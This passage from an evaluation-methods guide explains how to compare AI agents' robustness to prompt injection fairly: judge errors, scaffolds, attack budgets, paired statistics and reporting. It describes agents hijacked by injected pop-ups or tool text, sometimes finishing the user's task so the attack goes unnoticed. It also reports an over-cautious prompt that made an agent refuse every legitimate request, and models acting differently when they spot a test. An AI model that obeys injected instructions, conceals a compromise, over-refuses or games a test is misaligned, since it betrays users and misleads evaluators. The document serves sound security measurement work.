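| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's tools | 31.2% | 20.2% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Operator, every request approved | 30.9% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 17.8% |

Claude and Operator are almost equally vulnerable if an attack counts as successful when it works in at least one run. But attacks worked in every run in about twice as many cases against Claude, while Operator more often failed in only some of the runs. An attacker who gets several chances would therefore find the two about equally easy to attack, while one who gets a single chance would do slightly better against Claude.

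### Two judges in INFUSE

A person or program has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and can get it wrong. INFUSE, the October 2026 command-line benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, and the researchers collected 26,220 runs from 19 models without defences. It scores every run in two ways, and web-agent tests use similar judges.

One judge is a language model, GPT-4o mini, which reads the whole run and determines whether the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The other is a program that looks for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. The average attack success rate was 19.6% with the language model and 15.4% with the program.

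| Model | ASR, language model as judge | ASR, program as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

Llama's attack success rate (ASR) is more than twice GPT-5.4's when success is judged by the language model, but lower than GPT-5.4's when it is judged by the program. The ranking of Haiku and Sonnet also reverses, though a spending limit cut Sonnet's runs short.

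The two judges disagreed in 10.8% of all runs, including those with defences. In about three quarters of these cases, only the language model counted the attack as a success, usually because the agent had started on the attacker's goal without producing the result the program checks for. In the rest, only the program did, often because something the agent would have done anyway resembled the attack. The two judges therefore partly measure different stages of an attack, much like WASP's two rates.

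Nguyen and colleagues also had people label 219 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. GPT-4o mini missed 24 of the 60 successful attacks that people had identified, or 40%, and wrongly counted 13 of 151 failed attacks as successes. If s is the share of real successes that a judge recognises and f is the share of failed attacks it counts by mistake, then

measured ASR = s × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

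With s = 0.60 and f = 0.086, a true ASR of 5% would appear as 11%, and one of 40% would appear as 29%. An eightfold difference would shrink to less than threefold. The real errors are probably smaller, because the researchers deliberately included many runs on which automated judges had disagreed.

A majority vote of three models from different companies agreed with the human labels much more closely than GPT-4o mini alone did. The vote scored 0.92 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini was also 2.4 points more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards others. That bias is too small to explain the large gaps in INFUSE, but it could change the order of models with close scores.

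*RedTeamCUA* uses programs to measure attack success rate (ASR) because injected text can mislead a language model that reads it while judging the outcome. It still relies on GPT-4o to decide whether an agent attempted the attacker's goal, since an attempt may leave nothing for a program to find.

### Refusals, stalls and crashes

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano both had an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.4% in INFUSE. Under attack, GPT-5 Nano's task completion rate fell only slightly, from 65.0% to 63.3%, while Haiku's fell 22.4 points, from 75.0% to 52.6%. Attacks therefore seem to disrupt Haiku's work much more, which ASR alone doesn't show. The size of Haiku's loss is uncertain because its completion rate without attacks comes from only 40 runs, and the loss was just 9.2 points when test scripts judged the work.

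In the full runs of *RedTeamCUA*, Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished the user's task every time an attack succeeded, so a user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

A table with just one column for failed attacks combines very different outcomes. An agent that recognises an injection may carry on with the task, as the user wants, or it may stop, which is secure but leaves the work undone. Of 100 runs that INFUSE's judge labelled as refusals, 98 ended without the user's task completed. Some agents stopped because they believed a false rule or error message that the attacker had planted, and such a refusal is a successful attack if the attacker wanted to stop the work.

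Refusals can also bring an ASR down to zero, but the agent may then refuse legitimate requests too. *SentryBench* (2026), which tests agents for public-safety work, added a caution to the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ASR fell from 3.7% to zero, but the share of legitimate requests the agent refused rose from 44.4% to 100%.

An agent that stalls before finishing its task has not refused the attack. In *RedTeamCUA*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 suddenly stopped in ten of the 50 full runs without saying that it had seen an attack. Counting those runs as resistance would credit the model with judgement it may not have. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) found a similar problem with attacks that pass through a coding agent to a web application. Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build let through 86% to 91% of the attacks, and the differences between them came from failures to carry out actions. Similar failures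 also disrupted their legitimate work, and the researchers saw no sign that any agent was better at rejecting malicious requests.

A run that crashes, for example because a page is too long for the model to read, doesn't show whether the attack would have worked. *SentryBench* therefore assigns no outcome to runs that end in an error or that a content filter stops, and counts them separately. Readers need that count because missing runs can change the result. In *RedTeamCUA*, the 83% ASR for Opus 4.5 comes from 38 of 46 runs, while most of the other models had 50. The ASR would be 76% if the four missing runs had all been failed attacks, and 84% if they had all been successful.

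### Scoring only the tasks a model can do

Counting only the tasks that a model completes on clean pages keeps an incapable model from looking secure. The decoy-icon study applied this rule to individual screenshots. *RedTeamCUA* applied a version of it to whole agents by first checking that each one could do the legitimate tasks. It left out UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which struggled even to open files.

One objection to excluding the tasks a model fails is that each model then faces a different test. A weak model is tested only on easy tasks, which tend to be short and give an attack fewer chances, while a strong model is also tested on difficult ones. Excluding failed tasks also leaves out some harmful attacks, because an agent can fail the user's task and still hand over a password.

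Suppose a strong model and a weak model are equally likely to follow any attack they encounter. On 60 easy tasks, attacks succeed against both models 10% of the time. On 40 hard tasks, they succeed against the strong model 40% of the time. The weak model can't complete the hard tasks and gets lost before reaching the attack in half of them, so attacks succeed against it only 20% of the time.

| Tasks counted | Strong model | Weak model |
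|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 22% | 14% |
| Tasks that each model can do when clean | 22% | 10% |
| The 60 tasks that both can do | 10% | 10% |

Scoring each model on its own tasks widens the false gap here from 8 to 12 points. Only comparing them on the shared tasks shows that the models are equally robust.

The remedy is to report the ASR for both the shared subset and the full set, with the number of tasks in each. The shared subset is better for comparing models, while the ASR on the full set is closer to the risk a user takes by giving the agent all of those tasks. But the shared subset shrinks with each weak model added to the comparison, until only short, easy tasks remain, and two strong models may differ most on the tasks it leaves out. Testers can avoid this by also comparing the strong models on the larger set of tasks they share with each other.

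Luck also affects which tasks qualify. A model that completes a task half the time could pass or fail a single clean run, so testers need several clean runs per task before deciding what the model can do.

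## Designing a fair comparison

A model's rank can depend on the scaffold, the safeguards, the attacks and the scoring, so a tester has to hold each of these constant or vary it on purpose. A fair comparison takes eight steps:

1. State whether the question is about models or finished products.
2. Fix all versions and settings.
3. Run every model in at least two scaffolds.
4. Make three versions of each page: clean, with a harmless pop-up, and with the attack.
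5. Confirm that the attack reached the model.
6. Give every model the same attack budget.
7. Score all runs by the same rules.
8. Report the results with their margins of error.

### State the question

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not be a fair test, however many patients it had. They consider two ASRs comparable only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare ("conceptual coherence") and the tests measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity").

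Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from jailbreaks. One study reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. But its own method got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model, 50 times each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

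To avoid such mismatches, they recommend writing down a threat model before the test. It defines what counts as success, the range of attacks and goals the test should represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. For example, a pop-up test might measure the share of shopping tasks in which an advertiser who doesn't know the user's request gets the agent to enter a password on the first attempt. Safeguards must be off if the test compares models and on if it compares products.

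"Which model is safest?" is too vague a question. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got a different ranking on each. Llama 3.1 8B scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks but second-worst at resisting injected instructions. These results don't conflict, because the benchmarks test different behaviour, but a buyer who used one in place of the other would choose badly.

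### Fix versions and settings

The tester should record the exact model version, page view, thinking mode, temperature, step limit and safeguards, and check that the software applies them. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 on one benchmark but at the provider's default on another, because the second benchmark's software never passed a temperature on. Alternating runs between the models also helps, because a provider's unannounced update is then less likely to affect only one of them.

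Comparing a model with itself is a useful check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, along with positive controls, which are cases where the tester knows that a difference exists. Karamchandani and colleagues ran 203 cases three times in each of two test conditions with identical inputs, and GPT-5-mini's attack success rates in the two differed by 2.1 points. A two-point gap between different models in a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that one resists attacks better than the other.

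### Cross every model with every scaffold

Testers can run every model in every scaffold instead of choosing between a common scaffold and each developer's own. The invented example below has two models and two versions of a scaffold that differ only in how they show the page to the model.

| | ASR, screenshots | ASR, accessibility tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 15% | 17.5% |
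| A minus B | −10 points | +15 points | +2.5 points |

Moving from screenshots to the tree adds 20 points to A's ASR and takes 5 points off B's. The difference between these changes is the interaction:

(30 − 10) − (15 − 20) = 25 points

In the earlier formula, ASR(m, s) = a + bₘ + cₛ + dₘₛ, the overall average a is 18.75%. The model's effect bₘ is 1.25 points up or down, the scaffold's effect cₛ is 3.75 points, and the effect specific to each pair, dₘₛ, is 6.25 points. The effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold is therefore five times as large as the effect of the model alone.

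The average, which is lower for B, assumes that users split their tasks equally between the two page views. If a share w of tasks uses the tree, A's ASR is 10 + 20w and B's is 20 − 5w, and the two are equal when w is 0.4. A is safer for anyone who uses the tree for fewer than 40% of their tasks, and B for anyone who uses it for more. Because the ranking depends on this share, the tester should publish all four rates.

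With 300 independent runs in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 8.7 points, twice the margin on the difference between the two averages. Measuring the interaction as precisely as that difference would take four times as many runs.

Real interactions can be even larger than this one. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo's text-based tasks. They placed the same malicious text either in the output of a tool (a function the agent can call) or in the tool's description. The average ASR differed little, at 37.5% for outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, but Gemini 3 Flash went from 8.8% for outputs to 74.6% for descriptions, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order. Some of those pairs may have been close enough to flip by chance,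 but chance can't explain the changes for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1.

The tester has to run the full set of attack cases on every combination of model and scaffold. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main INFUSE test in one scaffold, then tried two others only on cases where the attack had already worked in the first. They acknowledge that this shows whether attacks carry over but can't give an attack success rate (ASR) for the other two scaffolds. The follow-up test would miss every attack that works only in those two.

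### Make three versions of each page

Pairing each attacked page with a clean copy, as *BrowseSafe++* does, isolates the effect of the attack. A third version should have a harmless pop-up with the same size, position and buttons. Suppose two agents each click the attacker's button on 30% of pages, but one clicks the harmless pop-up's button on 28% of pages and the other on 2%. The first agent probably clicks pop-ups whether or not they are attacks, while the second is responding to something in the attack itself. Some of the harmless pop-ups should be necessary for the task, such as a login box.

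The tester should also save the exact input the model received at every step and check that it contains the attack. For text, a search is enough. For screenshots, the pop-up has to be inside the image and large enough to read after the software shrinks the image. The report can then give the attack success rate (ASR) both for all runs and for the runs in which the model received the attack.

The second rate also has a weakness, because a model that browses poorly may reach only the attacks on easy tasks. Placing the attack on a page that every run must pass through, such as the first page, reduces this problem. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them complete when there is no attack reduces it further.

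### Give every model the same attack budget

An equal budget means the same number of attempts, the same computing power, the same information about the target and the same effort in developing the attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much that effort can matter. The strongest existing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11% against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them reached 81%. Comparing this 81% with another model's result on the old attacks would not show which model is more resistant.

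CAISI developed the attacks on a random subset of user tasks and measured them on the rest. This is good practice for any adaptive test, since it shows whether an attack works on tasks it wasn't written for.

The choice of attacking model may bias a comparison even when every target faces the same attacks. In *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, Silva, Messias and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten attacks that tried to make an agent reveal a planted secret while summarising a document. They then ran each attack, unchanged, 30 times against three models. The secret leaked in 61.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 42.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with Opus 4.8. The researchers warn that Opus 4.8 may have the same blind spots as attacker and target, and so may have failed to write the attacks that would have fooled it. Using two or more attackers from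 different model families, and reporting the results for each separately, would help to show whether this had happened.

### Check the judge for each model

A judge whose errors differ between models can make equally resistant models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's runs, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge recognised 76% of real successes and counted 16% of failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

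Such errors can reverse a ranking. The same researchers cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. With a language model as the judge, Haiku's ASR was 64% and Sonnet's was 36%.

People should therefore label a sample of runs from every model, without knowing which model produced them. The tester can then solve the earlier formula for judge errors, where s is the share of successes recognised and f the share of failures miscounted, for the true rate:

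true ASR = (measured ASR − f) / (s − f)

For the two models above, this gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), which both equal 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, which are uncertain when the sample of labels is small.

The choice of judge also adds uncertainty that ordinary error margins leave out. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) reports that changing the judge can significantly change the ASR even when the attacks and the models' outputs stay the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that standard errors are 53% to 70% too small when they ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. More runs don't solve this, because every run shares the same judge, so the tester needs to rescore the saved runs with several judges.

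The tester should also decide how to count crashed and unreadable runs before seeing any results. *PACE* (2026), a study of a defence for agents, reports technical failures as a separate rate and leaves any result with more than 5% of them out of its main table. Wang and colleagues audited safety benchmarks and found that the share of usable outputs on one injection test ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. They counted every unusable output first as safe and then as a successful attack, which gives a range of possible attack success rates for each model. If two models' ranges overlap, the unusable outputs alone could determine which one ranks higher.

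### Test the difference on shared pages

Suppose two models face the same 300 attacked pages, once each.

| | Attack fools B | Attack doesn't fool B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fools A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Attack doesn't fool A | 9 | 231 | 240 |
| Total | 45 | 255 | 300 |

A's ASR is 20% and B's is 15%, a difference of 5 points. The usual method treats the two rates as if they came from separate sets of pages:

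SE = √[0.20 × 0.80 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300] ≈ 3.1 points

SE is the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. Here the interval runs from about −1.1 to 11.1 points and includes zero, so the two models might be equally vulnerable.

But the pages are the same, and 36 of them fooled both models. Some pages are simply harder to resist, which affects A and B alike and so cancels out of the difference. A paired calculation uses this fact. If b is the number of pages that fool only A, c the number that fool only B, and n the total, then

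SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

With b = 24, c = 9 and n = 300, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval runs from about 1.3 to 8.7. The same data now show that A is more vulnerable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends publishing paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions. Calculating these differences requires each model's result on every page, so testers need to keep those results, and publish them if outsiders are to do the calculation too.

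McNemar's test is a simpler way to answer the same question. It leaves out the 267 pages on which the models had the same outcome, because these don't help to tell the models apart. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the remaining 33 pages would be equally likely to fool only A or only B. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 9, in either direction, would then happen about 1.4% of the time. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) uses this test to compare agents with and without a defence on the same attacks. The defence made a significant difference in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, the undefended model's ASR was already below 3%, so the defence had little room to lower it.

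The 1.4% is convincing for a single planned comparison, but six models make 15 pairs, and with that many tests some may look significant by luck. Holm's correction accounts for this by ordering the results from the smallest probability to the largest and giving each its own threshold. The smallest must be below 5%/15, or 0.33%, the next below 5%/14, and so on until one fails. If 1.4% were the smallest of the 15, it would not pass. Karamchandani and colleagues applied the correction to ten tests on one benchmark, and only one result remained significant.

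### Count tasks as well as pages

These calculations assume that the 300 pages are independent. They rarely are, since testers usually combine a few tasks with several attacks each. Miller's remedy is to group related items into clusters and calculate the error from the clusters:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ ( Σ (d − d̄) )² ]

Here d is the difference between the two models on one page and d̄ is the average difference. The inner sum covers the pages in one cluster, and the outer sum covers the clusters. If pages in a cluster tend to favour the same model, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows. On one reading test, Miller found the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

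Suppose the 300 pages came from 60 tasks with five attacks each, and the differences within a task had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, and the interval would run from −0.5 to 10.5 points, so the evidence that A is more vulnerable would no longer be conclusive. McNemar's test in its basic form also ignores this correlation. A common alternative is to draw whole tasks at random many times and recalculate the difference each time, as Karamchandani and colleagues did with 10,000 draws. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for paired and clustered comparisons.

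### What a zero can prove

If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how reliably agents operate networks, uses the statistical rule of three to set the number of runs. Under this rule, a tester needs about 300 independent runs without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1%.

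In Anthropic's July browser test, none of the 1,290 attack attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 3/1,290, or 0.23%. But the test made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. If all ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 129 independent observations, and the bound would be about 2.3%. The right figure is somewhere between the two. Without safeguards, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came from 11 scenarios, so treating the attempts as independent is too optimistic.

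Silva and colleagues' zero for Opus 4.8 is a more extreme case. Treating all 300 runs as independent would give an upper bound of 1%, but the runs used only ten different attacks. If only the attacks were independent, the bound would be about 26%. Three of the ten also failed against every model, so they provided no evidence that Opus was better than the others. A table that reports "0%" should also give the upper bound and the number of distinct scenarios tested.

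### How many pages, and at what cost

Small tests can detect only large differences. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes about its own results that, with 20 attacks on a model, a measured ASR of 20% has a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 42%. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had about 252 runs per model and condition, and could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points.

A tester can calculate the required number of pages in advance. For a paired test with one run per page, it is approximately

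n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and q is the share of pages on which the two models have different outcomes. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With q at 11%, as in the example above, detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 340 independent pages, and detecting 3 points would take about 950. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, requires 969 questions to detect 3 points.

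With four models, two scaffolds, 340 pages and three versions of each page, the test needs 8,160 runs. At a hypothetical 50 cents per run, the total would be about $4,100. Allowing an adaptive attacker 64 attempts per page would raise it to as much as $90,000. A sensible compromise is to run the fixed attacks on every page and the adaptive ones on a random subset, chosen before anyone sees any results.

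Repeating runs also costs money, and it helps only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, a second run of every question reduces the variance by a third and four runs halve it, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For a given number of runs, new pages are therefore better than repeats, as long as the tester can make good ones. When the set is fixed, repeats are still worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a coding test with 164 questions on which two models had to differ by 11 points for the unpaired method to separate them, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated runs.

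Lowering the temperature, as the first pop-up study did, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. Miller shows that a lower temperature can turn a model that fails a question 60% of the time into one that fails it every time. The runs then look consistent, but the result depends more on which questions the tester chose. The test also measures the model at a setting its customers may not use.

### Old tests, recognisable tests and interested testers

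A public test set can lose value even if no developer trains on it, because agents with web access may look up the answers. In tests of hacking skill, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used solutions from the internet in three cases and o3 in one. Public sets also contain faults. CAISI spent several days repairing bugs in AgentDojo and adding new kinds of harm, and scores from before and after such changes aren't strictly comparable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues plan regular updates to their benchmark for the same reason.

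When the attacks in a test keep changing, it is hard to tell whether a new model is more resistant or the new attacks are weaker. The best protection is to keep part of the test private and rerun a few older models on every new version. Changes in their scores show how much harder or easier the test has become.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Karamchandani and colleagues examined a benchmark in which many of the attacker's tools had names that openly described an attack. When they gave those tools neutral names and left the attack itself unchanged, the ASR rose from 36.7% to 48.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

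In a second experiment, on another benchmark, changing neutral names to threatening ones lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5-mini by 11.0 points. Changing them to harmless names of the same length and form lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of the effect did not depend on threatening words. This makes it less certain that suspicion of a test, or of the tool, explains the first experiment's result.

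Odd addresses, thin content or placeholder links on imitation websites can show a model that it is being tested. A tester can remove these signs and rerun a sample of pages to see whether the models' ranking changes. It also helps to search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about tests, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Many testers, including Anthropic and PromptArmor, have a commercial interest in the result. Gray Swan designed its competition with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, so some of the companies being tested had a say in the rules.

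The tester can make the comparison fairer by settling the pages, exclusions and analysis before the first run. Karamchandani and colleagues saved their altered test cases with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change. Developers in the comparison should all get the same access to the attacks, or none should get any. An independent group should hold the private part of the test and publish the results even if a sponsor dislikes them.

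### Reporting checklist

A published comparison should include:

- the question, the attacker's knowledge and powers, and the definition of success
- model versions, test dates, settings and safeguards
- the ASR for each model in each scaffold, ahead of any average
- the clean success rate and the response to harmless pop-ups
- the share of runs in which the attack reached the model
- the attacker, the number of attempts and the tasks used to develop the attacks
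- the unit behind each ASR, the number of failed runs and the judge's error rates for each model
- paired differences with intervals that allow for clustering, and an upper bound for every zero
- the result for every page, so that others can repeat the analysis
- who paid for the test, who wrote the attacks and which developers had already seen them
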